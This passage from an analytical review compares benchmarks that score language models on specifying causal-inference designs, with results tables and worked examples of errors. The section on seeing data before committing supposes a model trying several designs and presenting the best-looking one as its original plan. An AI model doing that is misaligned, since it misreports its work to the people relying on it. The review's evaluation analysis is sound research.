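The model must name every required control and no bad ones. It can include or leave out any other column. With ten such neutral columns, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of controls would pass. Allowing this choice is sensible, since analysts often add variables that predict the outcome just to make an estimate more precise. Sawarni and colleagues report the two conditions separately, so a reader can see whether a model tends to leave out confounders or to add variables it shouldn't.

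The difficulty of the check depends on M. In a simple lottery, M is empty, and a model can fail only by naming a bad control. For the home-visit questions, M contains all 25 characteristics that researchers recorded at the start. A model that names only 24 of them fails, even if the missing one barely matters.

The check can also reject a valid set of controls, because there may be more than one minimal set. Suppose richer districts have bigger school budgets, which pay for tutoring, and also have better-off parents, whose help raises test scores. If those are the only links, an analyst studying the effect of tutoring on scores can adjust for either the school budget or parents' income. If the reference lists the budget, a model that adjusts for parents' income fails the check.

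Another difficulty is that the check treats each bad control as bad regardless of what else the analyst adjusts for. In the example of civic engagement spreading between friends, controlling for the friendship introduces bias, but the analyst can remove it by also adjusting for one friend's character. A model that adjusted for both would still fail the check if friendship were on the list of bad controls.

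Harmful controls can also pass. In a comparison of voters with non-voters, the Michigan letter is a bad control, but it isn't a post-treatment variable, a mediator or a collider. A model that included it would pass unless whoever wrote the list had thought of it.

Finally, the check covers only the list of controls the model submits, not its code. The code might omit a listed variable, or treat the effect of age as a straight line when turnout rises with age and then falls. Either mistake could bias the estimate without changing the score on controls.

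### The all-checks-pass score

Sawarni and colleagues check six parts of a specification: the design, causal quantity, treatment, outcome, controls and design-specific entries. They combine these checks into one strict score, under which a specification is fully correct only if it passes all six.

Requiring an analysis to pass all six checks makes sense because one mistake, such as a wrong cutoff or a mediator among the controls, can invalidate an otherwise good analysis. But this rule lowers scores quickly. If a model passed each check 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would pass all six only 53% of the time. In practice the mistakes are often related, since a model that misses an instrument will usually get the causal quantity wrong too.

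The score is also harder to earn for some designs. A regression discontinuity specification has two more entries to get right than a conditional exogeneity specification, although conditional exogeneity may require a long list of controls.

### One submission, field by field

Sawarni and colleagues give the reference design, treatment, outcome, instrument and causal quantity for their question about the Michigan experiment. The example below uses an invented submission and assumes that the reference also has "yes" for the encouragement flag, requires no controls, and lists turnout in November 2008 as a bad control.

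| Check | Submission | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Instrumental variable | Instrumental variable | Pass |
| Causal quantity | LATE | LATE | Pass |
| Treatment | Voted in November 2007 | Voted in November 2007 | Pass |
| Outcome | Voted in January 2008 | Voted in January 2008 | Pass |
| Instrument | Mailing group | Mailing group | Pass |
| Encouragement flag | Yes | Yes | Pass |
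| Required controls | Birth year, household size, turnout in 2004, 2006 and November 2008 | None | Pass |
| Bad controls | Same list | Turnout in November 2008 | Fail |
| Full specification | | | Fail |

The model correctly identifies the letter as an instrument rather than the treatment, which is the hard part of the question. But it controls for people's whole voting record, including an election held after the outcome, which is an easy mistake to make with a voter file.

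This matters because voting in November 2007 may have made people more likely to vote in November 2008. Some people who voted in 2008 did so because the letter had started a habit, while the others were probably keener on politics to begin with. So among 2008 voters, people who got the letter are no longer comparable with people who didn't. If the model removed this one variable, it would pass every check. Removing birth year or household size would not change its score.

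The same checks would rank the three analyses of the made-up mailing differently from the rules based on estimates. A model that produced analysis A would probably describe it as a randomised trial with the letter as the treatment, and would fail on the design, causal quantity, treatment and instrument. Analysis B has the right treatment, but it compares voters with non-voters, which is the wrong design, and has no instrument. Analysis C, which treated the nines as data, would pass every check, although its estimate was the furthest from the reference.

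A and the invented submission both fail on the full specification score, so only the individual checks show that one model misunderstood the question and the other used one control too many.

### Other ways to mark a design

CauSciBench, CausalVerify and *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) use different methods. InterveneBench tests whether models can design studies of real policies, and draws on 744 published studies in areas such as health, housing and employment. Language-model agents extracted the design of each study, and four specialists with graduate training in economics and public policy reviewed the results.

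| | CausalReasoningBenchmark | CauSciBench | CausalVerify (paired test) | InterveneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Labels and column names | Method and variables | Mostly free text in named fields | One of five designs, plus free text |
| How it is marked | Program | Comparison with annotations | Language-model agents, under the authors' rulings | A language model with a marking scheme |
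| When the model gets the data | At the start | At the start | Its code opens the data after the model commits to a design | Never |
| Causal quantity | Exact label | No separate score | Critical field | No separate score |
| Controls | Required and bad lists | One accuracy score | Recorded, but not critical | Share of reference controls named |
| Overall design score | Pass only if every check passes | None | Pass only if no critical field mismatches | 45 points, rescaled to 0–1 |

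### Labels or free text

Acharya and colleagues score the choice of method with an F1 score, and they report separate accuracies for the treatment, outcome and controls. For any one method, F1 combines precision P (the share of the model's uses of the method that were correct) with recall R (the share of questions needing the method on which the model used it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose six questions need ordinary regression and four need an instrument, and a model uses ordinary regression every time. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for regression and zero for instruments, so the average over the two methods is 0.375. Averaging F1 over methods therefore penalises a model that always uses the same method more than accuracy does. Pooling all ten questions before calculating F1 removes this advantage, because the result is then 0.60, the same as accuracy.

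Separate accuracies are easy to read, but a single figure for controls doesn't distinguish leaving out a confounder from adding a mediator. Acharya and colleagues record the instrument in their annotation for Card's study of schooling, but don't include it in their variable scores. A model that chose a bad instrument could therefore get full marks for method and variables, and the mistake would show up only in its estimate.

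They don't score the causal quantity separately either, and the wording of some questions would make that difficult. When they adapt textbook questions, they remove the names of methods and causal quantities to avoid giving away the answer. Their question for Card's study is "What is the effect of education on earnings?" It doesn't say whose earnings, so a model could reasonably choose the ATE or the LATE. The Michigan question avoids this ambiguity by describing the compliers.

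Zhang and colleagues ask for much more detail in CausalVerify's paired test. The model's "causal-design representation" has four parts: the design family, a subtype, a core section and a section specific to the family. The families are difference-in-differences, instrumental variables, regression discontinuity and event studies, which measure how an outcome such as a share price changes around a dated event. The core section has 13 required fields:

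- the causal quantity, the treatment, the outcome, and the coefficient that will measure the effect;
- the source of comparison, the conditions under which it is valid, and the assumptions behind it;
- the sample, the unit of analysis, and the structure of the data over time;
- the controls, the fixed effects (separate baselines for units or periods), and the clustering (which observations the standard error treats as related).

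Many of these fields can't be expressed as column names. For example, a model can explain that it will compare only cities on either side of a border, or that it needs the exclusion restriction. An omission usually counts as a result rather than making the design invalid. Zhang and colleagues reject a design as invalid only if it names no recognised family, has no proper core section, or leaves the causal quantity, outcome or target coefficient blank.

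The drawback is that somebody has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues used language-model agents, working under the authors' rulings, to judge each free-text field as a match, a material mismatch, not applicable or unresolved. The agents didn't know which model had written a design or how its code had performed. They judged all the designs for each paper together, which helped them interpret the reference consistently. Even so, the pass rate depended heavily on which mismatches the reviewers counted.

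In the main study, a design passes if it has no countable mismatch in the family or in five critical fields: the causal quantity, the target coefficient, the treatment, the scale of the variables, and the comparison group and sample. Controls aren't among these fields. In a pilot, GPT-5.6 proposed adjusting for latitude and continent in a study whose reference design left them out, and the reviewers recorded this without failing the design. That seems fair when the extra controls are harmless, but a mediator among the controls wouldn't by itself fail the design either. Sawarni and colleagues' check would reject the mediator if it were on the list of bad controls.

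Shi and colleagues use a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare each answer with the reference, and instruct it to accept anything clearly equivalent. For example, one reference design was "Regression Discontinuity (RD)", and a model answered "Sharp RD on clinical BP thresholds in panel setting". Exact string matching would mark this answer wrong, even though it names the same design.

The evidence that the marking is reliable is thin. Experts reworded the reference answers for a random 5% of the 74 test questions, or about four, and Gemini's scores stayed stable. Rewording also can't reveal a mistake the grader makes consistently.

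### Before or after seeing the data

Sawarni and colleagues prompt the model to estimate the effect and then fill in the specification. A model could therefore try several designs, choose the one with the neatest result and describe it as its original plan, and the specification would look the same as if it had planned that design from the start.

Access to the data has advantages, however. The Michigan file has a column called "voted", which the notes describe as a yes-or-no indicator for voting. Sawarni and colleagues print three rows of the file, all from the control group, and "voted" is blank in each. The column is therefore probably not the turnout record the analysis needs, and a model that read only the notes could easily miss this.

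Zhang and colleagues make the model commit to a design first, much as researchers sometimes register an analysis plan before collecting data. The model reads a research question, a description of the data and some institutional background. These texts leave out the name of the method, any claim that its assumptions hold, and the direction and significance of the result. As soon as the model returns a valid design, a program computes a hash of it, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of the design.

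A fresh call then gives the model its own design word for word, along with the column names, data types and row count of the synthetic twin. The model writes a program without seeing any values, and the program opens the data in a sealed environment. The hash shows that the design under review is the one the model gave at the start, but not that the code follows it.

The order prevents a model from choosing a design to suit the results, but it also prevents sensible revisions. In one pilot task, a model planned to use at least 120 trading days before an event to work out how each share normally behaved. The twin had only 60 trading days per firm. The model's program checked for the minimum and stopped, so it produced no estimates. An analyst with the file open would have noticed the problem immediately and chosen a shorter period. The design also departed from the reference in other ways.

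Shi and colleagues' test gives the model no data to analyse. The model gets the policy's name, type, region, dates and aim, with a description of the dataset. It then chooses one of five designs: difference-in-differences, instrumental variables, regression discontinuity, synthetic control or propensity score matching. Synthetic control builds a comparison from a weighted mix of untreated places, and propensity score matching pairs treated and untreated cases that had a similar chance of treatment. Coding mistakes can't affect the score, but the model also has no chance to discover that a design is unworkable with the actual records.

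A model might also remember the published study instead of working out a design. Shi and colleagues therefore use 74 papers from 2025 as their main test set and keep the 670 older ones separate. GPT-5.1 scored 0.746 on the older papers and 0.578 on the newer ones. They think this gap probably reflects memory.

### Credit for a partly correct design

Where Sawarni and colleagues fail a specification for any mistake, Shi and colleagues award points for each part:

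| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Design | 10 or 0 |
| Variable measuring the policy | 10, 5 or 0 |
| Treatment and control groups | 10, 5 or 0 |
| Controls | 5 for naming over half the reference controls, 2 for fewer, 0 for none |
| Outcome | 5 or 0 |
| Reasons for the design | 2 or 0, and only if the design is right |
| Predicted effect and explanation | 3 or 0 |

Partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless answer, but these weights are generous to bad designs. A model that chooses the wrong design and gets everything else right loses 12 of the 45 points and scores 0.73. A model that uses an instrument must also name it, but the marking scheme gives no points for the instrument's quality.

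The rule for controls is weaker still. A model gets all five points for naming more than half of the reference controls, and Gemini's instructions include no penalty for bad ones. The safest strategy is therefore to name every variable that might be relevant, including mediators and colliders. In the invented Michigan submission, including turnout in November 2008 was enough to make the full specification fail, but under this marking scheme, adding such a variable to an otherwise adequate list would not lower the score.

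The three points for the predicted effect and explanation are also hard to justify in a score for study design. A good design should be able to show that a policy had no effect or did harm. A model that proposes an excellent study but predicts the opposite result can lose more points for the prediction than it gains for explaining why the design is valid.

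## How large is the gap between recognising a method and specifying it?

Sawarni and colleagues report results for one model, GPT-5.3, on the current set of 174 questions. The model named the right design for 141 questions but got the full specification right for only 66. They call this difference their central finding and conclude that the model usually recognises the broad type of study but often gets the details wrong.

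| Check | Questions correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 141 | 81.0% |
| Causal quantity | 130 | 74.7% |
| Treatment | 152 | 87.4% |
| Outcome | 167 | 96.0% |
| Controls | 123 | 70.7% |
| – all required controls named | 132 | 75.9% |
| – no bad controls named | 164 | 94.3% |
| Design-specific entries | 158 | 90.8% |
| Full specification | 66 | 37.9% |

The 81.0% figure is the pass rate on a single check. The 37.9% figure counts only questions on which the model passed six checks, including that one, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

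### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

If mistakes on the six checks were independent of one another, the share of questions passing all of them would be the product of the six rates:

0.810 × 0.747 × 0.874 × 0.960 × 0.707 × 0.908 ≈ 0.326

Multiplying the rates predicts that GPT-5.3 would get about 57 questions right. It got 66, so the fall that Sawarni and colleagues found is slightly smaller than predicted. A model can produce this pattern without any special weakness in the details if it is right about five times in six on each of the six checks, which is GPT-5.3's average across them.

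GPT-5.3 scored 81.0% on the design check, slightly below that average, and did better on the treatment, the outcome and the design-specific entries, so the design check isn't unusually easy for it either. The size of the gap therefore depends on which check one compares with the full specification. It is 43 points for the design, 58 for the outcome and 33 for the controls.

Independence is an assumption, and the same six rates could have produced very different full scores. GPT-5.3 failed 173 checks in total across 174 questions. If each failure had fallen on a different question, only one question would have passed every check. If the failures had overlapped as much as possible, 123 would have passed, because 51 had the wrong controls. The actual figure of 66 (37.9%) is close to what independence predicts, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from roughly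 31% to 45%, even before allowing for the many questions that share a study.

Two tendencies seem to cancel out. Some misunderstandings make a model fail several checks on the same question, which leaves more of the other questions without mistakes. But other mistakes rarely occur together because they belong to different designs. Going by the percentages that Sawarni and colleagues give for each design, regression discontinuity accounts for 37 of the 44 mistakes about the causal quantity but only one of the 51 mistakes about controls. These two kinds of mistake can therefore coincide in at most eight questions, so at least 87 of the 108 failed specifications contain one or both.

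A fairer way to measure the gap is to look only at the 141 questions where the model named the right design. It got everything else right in 66 of them, or 47%, though an answer still had to pass five checks at once to count. Someone who reads a model's analysis and agrees with its choice of design should expect a mistake elsewhere in the specification about half the time, at least on questions like these.

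Sawarni and colleagues sort the mistakes into five families: controls, causal quantity, design, treatment or outcome, and design-specific entries. Of the failed specifications, 55% (about 59) had mistakes in only one family and 45% had mistakes in more than one. Roughly 125 of the 174 specifications (72%) were therefore either fully correct or wrong in only one family. A single mistake can still ruin an analysis if it is a missing confounder, whereas a mislabelled causal quantity may leave the code and the estimate unchanged.

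### Which details go wrong?

Sawarni and colleagues counted the mistakes in the 108 failed specifications. One question can appear in several rows.

| Mistake | Questions |
|---|---|
| Left out required controls | 42 |
| Included bad controls | 10 |
| Gave LATE when the reference was CATE | 28 |
| Gave LATE when the reference was CLATE, a LATE for people with a given characteristic | 7 |
| Another wrong causal quantity | 9 |
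| Chose a randomised trial when the reference was conditional exogeneity | 24 |
| Chose conditional exogeneity when the reference was difference-in-differences or an instrument | 7 |
| Another wrong design | 2 |
| Wrong treatment | 22 |
| Wrong outcome | 7 |
| Wrong entries for an instrumental variable design | 9 |
| Wrong entries for regression discontinuity or difference-in-differences | 7 |

GPT-5.3 left out required controls about four times as often as it included bad ones. A habit of listing few controls would produce this pattern even if the model was no better at spotting mediators and colliders than confounders, because a model that names no controls can't name a bad one.

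Two questions about gender quotas in parliaments illustrate the most common mistake, which is leaving out necessary controls. They come from Clayton and Zetterberg's 2018 study of whether quotas change government spending on public health. The design is difference-in-differences, and the reference requires controls for five characteristics of each country from an earlier period. The column names suggest that these are left-wing government, democracy, foreign aid, oil and trade. A country that is receiving more aid when it adopts a quota might have spent more on health anyway, in which case parallel trends would hold only among countries with similar aid. The model named no controls for either question. It did avoid the opposite mistake of controlling for the number of women in parliament, which a quota is meant to raise and which may be how it affects spending.

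In a question about siblings, the model went wrong earlier. The question comes from a study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. Simply comparing men with different shares of sisters among their siblings could mislead, because that share could partly reflect the parents' own attitudes. Some parents, for instance, might keep having children until they have a son. The researchers therefore use the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, since it is close to random, and adjust for the number of siblings. They have to assume that this sibling's sex affects a man's attitudes only by changing his share of sisters.

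GPT-5.3 correctly named the share of sisters as the treatment and the attitudes as the outcome. However, it chose conditional exogeneity as the design, gave the causal quantity as an ATE and named no instrument. One mistake therefore caused it to fail at least three checks. The instrument was a column in the file, but using it required recognising that it offered a better comparison than the treatment itself did.

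The 28 cases in which the model answered LATE instead of CATE are probably less serious. They all come from regression discontinuity questions, including one based on Ariga's 2015 study of whether incumbents have an advantage in Japanese elections. The model recognised the design but called the effect at the cutoff a LATE, a debatable label for this design. If the evaluator had accepted LATE in all 28 cases, up to 94 questions could have passed, which would raise the full score from 38% to 54%.

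### Results for each design

The totals combine designs on which GPT-5.3 had very different problems.

| Design | Questions | Right design | Full specification correct | Full specification correct, given the right design | Median estimate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 63% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 12% | 21.0% |
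| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 42% | 50.1% |
| Conditional exogeneity | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 75% | 4.0% |
| Randomised trial | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| All | 174 | 81.0% | 37.9% | 47% | 13.5% |

The 40 questions on conditional exogeneity greatly lower the overall design score. Without them, GPT-5.3 would have named the right design 93% of the time and got the full specification right 40% of the time, so the gap would be wider than in the overall results.

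All 24 wrong designs for conditional exogeneity come from questions about one study, of specialist home visits to infants. The notes list the 25 required controls and don't say that the visits were randomised. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the questions led the model to call the study a randomised trial. The reference label is also open to dispute. Either way, the errors look more like one repeated mistake than separate failures to recognise a design, and different wording might have prevented most of them.

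For difference-in-differences, about 19 of the 27 failed specifications had mistakes in the controls, while at most seven of the 67 questions had a mistake in the time or group columns. Sawarni and colleagues say that the model had particular trouble with those two columns, but their counts don't really support this. Difference-in-differences also has the highest full score of the four main designs.

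There are only 22 instrumental variable questions, so their scores are imprecise. A 95% interval for the full score of 36.4% would run from about 20% to 57%, which is too wide to judge reliably whether instruments are harder or easier to specify than conditional exogeneity.

### Where the design and the estimate part company

Apart from the single randomised trial, conditional exogeneity has GPT-5.3's smallest errors. It would have the largest if the model's estimates simply reflected its choice of design. Assuming the model returned an estimate every time, at least 20 of its 40 answers were within 4.0% of the reference. Only 16 of the 40 had the right design, so at least four of the answers within 4.0% had the wrong design label.

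There are two plausible reasons for this. The infants who got visits may have been similar enough to the others that a plain difference in means came close to the adjusted estimate, or the model may have called the study a randomised trial but adjusted for the infants' characteristics anyway. Sawarni and colleagues describe these answers as having no controls, but their percentages imply that at least four of the 24 named all 25 required controls, so those analyses may have been fine despite the wrong label.

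The instrumental variable results show the reverse. GPT-5.3 chose the right design for 19 of the 22 questions, but at least 11 of its estimates missed the reference by half or more. At least eight of those estimates must have been for questions where it chose the right design.

Instrumental variable estimates are easy to get wrong in this way because they are ratios, and a small change in the denominator can change the estimate a lot. For example, the plainest letter in the Michigan voting experiment raised November turnout by 1.4 percentage points. If a different set of controls changed that figure to 1.0 but did not change the letter's effect on January turnout, the estimated effect of voting would rise by 40%. A model can also name the right design and then choose the wrong instrument. Nine of the 22 questions had a mistake in the entries for the instrument or the encouragement flag, and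 at most three of those had the wrong design.

The specification errors suggest that GPT-5.3 needs to consider whether treatment was really random in conditional exogeneity problems, and to check its instrument and controls in instrumental variable problems. The design scores alone would suggest only that it needs help with conditional exogeneity, and the estimates alone only that it needs help with instruments.

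### Do other models show the same gap?

Acharya and colleagues tested older and smaller models on CauSciBench: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-Next-80B and Grok 4 Fast. They report separate scores on real studies for four of these models. The method score is an F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Method (F1) | Treatment | Outcome | Controls |
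|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.9 | 83.9% | 92.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7% | 95.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0% | 94.7% | 51.9% |

As with GPT-5.3, the outcome is the easiest variable, followed by the treatment and then the controls. This is probably because a question usually mentions its outcome and treatment but not its controls. For example, a question might ask for the effect of education on earnings without mentioning an adjustment for region. The model has to work out the controls from its knowledge of the subject.

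Method scores differ by 47 points between the best and worst models, but control scores differ by less than 7. o3, which had the best method score, named controls only slightly more accurately than GPT-4o-mini, which had by far the worst. This contrast is better evidence than the fall from 81% to 38% that recognising a method and specifying it are different skills, because it doesn't depend on combining several checks. If they were one skill, models much better at recognising methods should also have been clearly better at specifying them.

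Another possible explanation for the low control scores is the reference answers. Good analysts often choose different controls, so even an excellent model might match a published list only about half the time. The scores don't show how much of the problem lies with the models, but they make it hard to argue that progress in choosing methods has brought similar progress in matching researchers' choice of controls.

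Unlike Sawarni and colleagues, Acharya and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with choosing a method. They find that models, especially smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini, often fall back on ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression. On their question about schooling and wages, a model that did this would overlook the instrument, and its result could mix the effect of education with that of ability or family background, neither of which is in the file.

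GPT-5.3 made a similar mistake much less often. It replaced difference-in-differences or an instrument with conditional exogeneity in 7 of the 89 questions that needed one of those designs. Better models may explain part of the disagreement between the two groups, but the scoring differs too. An F1 score averaged over methods heavily penalises a model that overuses one of them. CauSciBench also includes matching as a method, and matching and regression can adjust for the same controls under the same assumption. A model that chose regression when the reference was matching could therefore lose marks for its method even though Sawarni and colleagues would accept its design.

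CauSciBench also shows that results depend heavily on the kind of data. Acharya and colleagues tried four styles of prompt with GPT-5-mini:

| Prompt | Real studies | Textbook examples | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 60.6 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| Chain of thought: reason in steps first | 53.8 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| Program of thought: reason by writing code | 49.6 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| ReAct: alternate between reasoning and actions | 51.8 | 82.5 | 65.8 |
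| Average method score (F1) | 54.0 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

With every prompt, the model did much worse on real studies than on textbook examples. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of variables, the extra work of preparing non-numeric data and the more complicated designs. The model may also have done better on the textbook examples because many of them use famous datasets that models are likely to have seen in training.

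GPT-5-mini chose methods for real studies better when asked directly than when given more elaborate prompts. o3 had the best method score in the table, but with chain-of-thought and ReAct prompts it produced complete code less than half the time.

The advantage of textbook questions doesn't appear in CausalReasoningBenchmark. GPT-5.3 named the right design for at least 92% of the research-paper questions but at most 56% of the textbook questions, mainly because of the home-visit study. Whether textbook examples are easier seems to depend on which ones the benchmark contains.

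There seem to be no published runs of newer models on either benchmark. *Causal AI Scientist* describes a later attempt at CauSciBench, but its main comparison includes GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Its agent chooses a method by working through a decision tree, then runs diagnostic checks on the assumptions and can change its choice before estimating anything. This approach gave the best average performance across model families, although some frontier models did well with other prompts. A fixed procedure could plausibly counter the tendency to default to regression. It is less clear that it would help with choosing controls, which depend on the subject of the study.

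### Recognising a design without the data

Even the first step, choosing a design, becomes much harder when models can't see a data file. InterveneBench gives models background information about a policy but no data to analyse. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose the same design as the published study 49% of the time on this benchmark. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score of the 12 models they tested without extra help, but Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at choosing designs, at 54%.

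Of the 74 studies in the main test, 42 used difference-in-differences, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the 12 models. The same strategy would score only 39% on CausalReasoningBenchmark, far below GPT-5.3's 81%.

A data file probably contains many clues to the design. A column with each candidate's margin of victory suggests regression discontinuity, and columns for country and year suggest difference-in-differences. A description of a policy usually leaves several designs open, and the researchers may have chosen theirs for reasons the description doesn't mention, so a model that disagrees with them isn't always wrong. But the comparison suggests that much of a model's apparent skill at choosing a design may come from reading column names.

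Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a system in which several language-model agents draft a design, test it on made-up data and criticise it. The results show that improving one part of an analysis doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others. With STRIDES, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for choosing designs rose from 52% to 65%, but its score for controls stayed at 57%. GPT-5.1's design score rose only from 49% to 52%, while its control score rose from 65% to 84%. The control score fell slightly for several other models, perhaps because agents that have to produce working code tend to choose simple specifications with few variables.

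The measured gap also depends on how much detail the evaluator requires. In CausalVerify's six-paper pilot, Zhang and colleagues found that the model named the right family of design every time. In the main study of nine models, only 12% of 187 designs had no critical mismatch with the reference on the first verdicts. The share for the same designs rose to 29% after the researchers stopped counting the field on conventions for statistical inference, and to 75% after they set aside 318 mismatches on points the models' instructions had left open.

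## Does a correct design lead to a correct estimate?

After a model chooses a design, it has to write the code, which can contain errors that a check on the design won't detect. GPT-5.3 recognised most of the questions that needed an instrument, but for at least half of those questions its estimate differed from the reference by 50% or more. CausalReasoningBenchmark doesn't show whether a better specification would have fixed those estimates, because nobody reran the analyses with the reference design. In the paired test of CausalVerify (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues reran other analyses this way. Their simpler code test measures how often a program runs but gives the wrong answer.

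### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

In the code test, a model gets a research question, a description of the data and a preview of the file. It must write a program in R, a statistical language, in one reply of at most 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). Of the 100 artificial datasets, 30 call for difference-in-differences, 24 for an event study, 24 for an instrument and 22 for regression discontinuity. An estimate counts as correct if it meets the 50% tolerance described earlier.

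Seven models made 100 attempts each, and 426 of the 700 attempts produced a program that ran. Of those programs, 66 (15.5%) gave a wrong estimate or no usable coefficient. This failure rate would be 27.2% at a tolerance of 10% and 14.1% at a tolerance of 100%.

| Model | Ran | Correct | Ran but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 4 |
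| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| All | 426 | 360 | 66 |

Kimi accounts for more than half of the failures, and without it the share would be 8.1%. The share is about 6% for the two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. Gemini's perfect record doesn't mean much, because 55 of its 100 replies hit the token limit.

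Many of the failures came from choosing the wrong number to report. For example, a difference-in-differences regression produces several coefficients, and a program can easily return the general difference between the two groups instead of the extra change in the treated group. Other programs used the wrong time window for an event study or mixed up the two stages of an instrumental variables analysis. The code test doesn't score designs, so some of these failures may have come from a wrong design.

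A comparison between programming languages suggests that design wasn't the only problem. Zhang and colleagues gave 30 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and o3 in both R and Python. Of the programs that ran, 1 of 60 failed in R and 14 of 58 failed in Python. The right design for a dataset doesn't depend on the language, so the extra failures probably came from the coding. R has many ready-made commands for causal analysis, which may explain the difference, but three models and 30 tasks are limited evidence.

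Reading a model's answer isn't a good way to find wrong estimates. In a simple keyword check, the text gave the true direction of the effect for 68% of correct analyses and 60% of incorrect ones. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't help much either. For six of the seven models, average confidence in correct and incorrect analyses differed by no more than 7.5 percentage points.

The 15.5% figure also depends on scoring decisions that Zhang and colleagues made after collecting most of the results. Under their first scoring method, 56.1% of the programs that ran counted as failures. They then changed the reference from the planted effect to the estimate from the same data, used a language model instead of pattern matching to find the coefficient, and accepted more ways of reporting an event study. These changes all seem reasonable, and the ranking of the models is the same under the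 first and last methods.

Far more programs failed to run than gave wrong estimates, often for reasons that had little to do with causal inference. When Zhang and colleagues later tested Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4, they first used a computing environment that lacked several common R packages. Only 17 of Qwen3's programs and 46 of DeepSeek's ran. After they added eleven packages, another 31 of the same programs ran, and 30 of those were correct. An evaluator who looked only at the first results would have greatly underestimated both models.

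### Two companies' models, one wrong number

In an earlier prototype, nine models each attempted just four tasks, one for each design. They named the right design in 35 of 36 cases, and their programs ran in 33. All nine programs for the event study gave the right estimate, as did all eight that ran for difference-in-differences.

On the regression discontinuity task, all nine programs ran but only six gave the right estimate. Of the other three, one was off by 59%, and two, from GPT-4o and DeepSeek, gave the answer of 5.075 mentioned earlier, against a reference of 1.428.

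Both programs used the truncated data, which left only about 21 observations for the estimate. With so few points, the lines fitted on each side of the cutoff can easily tilt the wrong way and create a much larger gap. The output still looks like an ordinary regression discontinuity result, so a reader would notice the problem only by checking the number of observations.

The two models, which come from different companies, agreed to three decimal places, but this only shows that they ran the same calculation. Someone who asked both as a precaution would have been reassured without good reason.

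### How the paired test works

The prototype led Zhang and colleagues to build a larger test that could separate design problems from code problems. The test uses 23 published papers and has four steps.

1. The benchmark's builders write a reference design for the paper, mostly with the help of Claude agents, and generate a synthetic twin from it. A sealed random draw decides whether the twin's effect is strongly positive, strongly negative or close to zero. A model that remembers the published result therefore gains nothing by repeating it. There are 20 versions of each twin, each with its own reference estimate.
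2. The model reads a brief about the paper and commits to a design.
3. Working from that design and the twin's column names, the model writes a Python program, which the evaluators run on all 20 datasets.
4. A new call repeats step 3 with the reference design in place of the model's own. The column names, limits and scoring rules stay the same.

The program recovers the reference on a dataset if its estimate is within half a standard error and its own standard error is close enough.

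A pilot with GPT-5.6 included Melissa Dell's study of the mita, a forced-labour system in colonial Peru. The model correctly proposed a regression discontinuity, but its running variable, unit of analysis and range around the cutoff differed from the reference. Its program ran on all 20 datasets but gave a wrong result on each. The estimates changed sign from one dataset to another, and the standard errors were 16 to 28 times too large. When GPT-5.6 received the reference design, it recovered the reference result on every dataset, so the errors came from the details of its own design rather than from its code.

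A second paper in the pilot, a study of import competition, showed that an estimate can fail to match even when the design is sound. GPT-5.6 reported the effect per $1,000 of imports, as its design specified, while the twin used a different unit. The estimate and the standard error were both off by a factor of about 1,055, so their ratio, and therefore the statistical significance, hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues decided that their own instructions were ambiguous and excluded the run.

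### What the reference design changed

Nine models attempted the 23 papers in the main study. After exclusions, 187 designs remained, each with 20 datasets. Recovery rose from 15.0% with the models' own designs to 51.5% with the reference designs, an increase of 36.5 percentage points (95% interval 26.8 to 46.9).

Zhang and colleagues also report how often the programs ran, which makes it possible to work out what happened to the rest:

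| Outcome | Model's own design | Reference design |
|---|---|---|
| Program didn't run | About 58% | About 45% |
| Program ran but missed | About 27% | About 4% |
| Program recovered the reference | 15.0% | 51.5% |

With the reference design, more than 90% of the remaining failures were programs that didn't run. The substitution helped a little by making more programs run, but that alone would have raised recovery to only about 20%. Most of the improvement came from programs that had already run but given the wrong answer.

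The pattern is even clearer in the 66 cases where the model's program ran under both designs. Recovery there rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. These cases over-represent stronger models and easier papers. Still, when these models had precise instructions and wrote a working program, they almost always got the right answer.

The rules made the task unusually hard, so the 48.5% that still failed isn't evidence that models can't carry out a correct design. Each model had one attempt and never saw an error message. Its program could use only three add-on libraries, for numbers, tables and file storage, so the model had to write methods such as two-stage least squares from scratch. The limit of 8,192 tokens also included any hidden reasoning. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes used all of it on reasoning and returned nothing, and 29 of the calls meant to produce a program hit the limit and gave nothing that ran.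 When GPT-4o used its own designs, its programs all broke the submission rules in the same way, and none worked.

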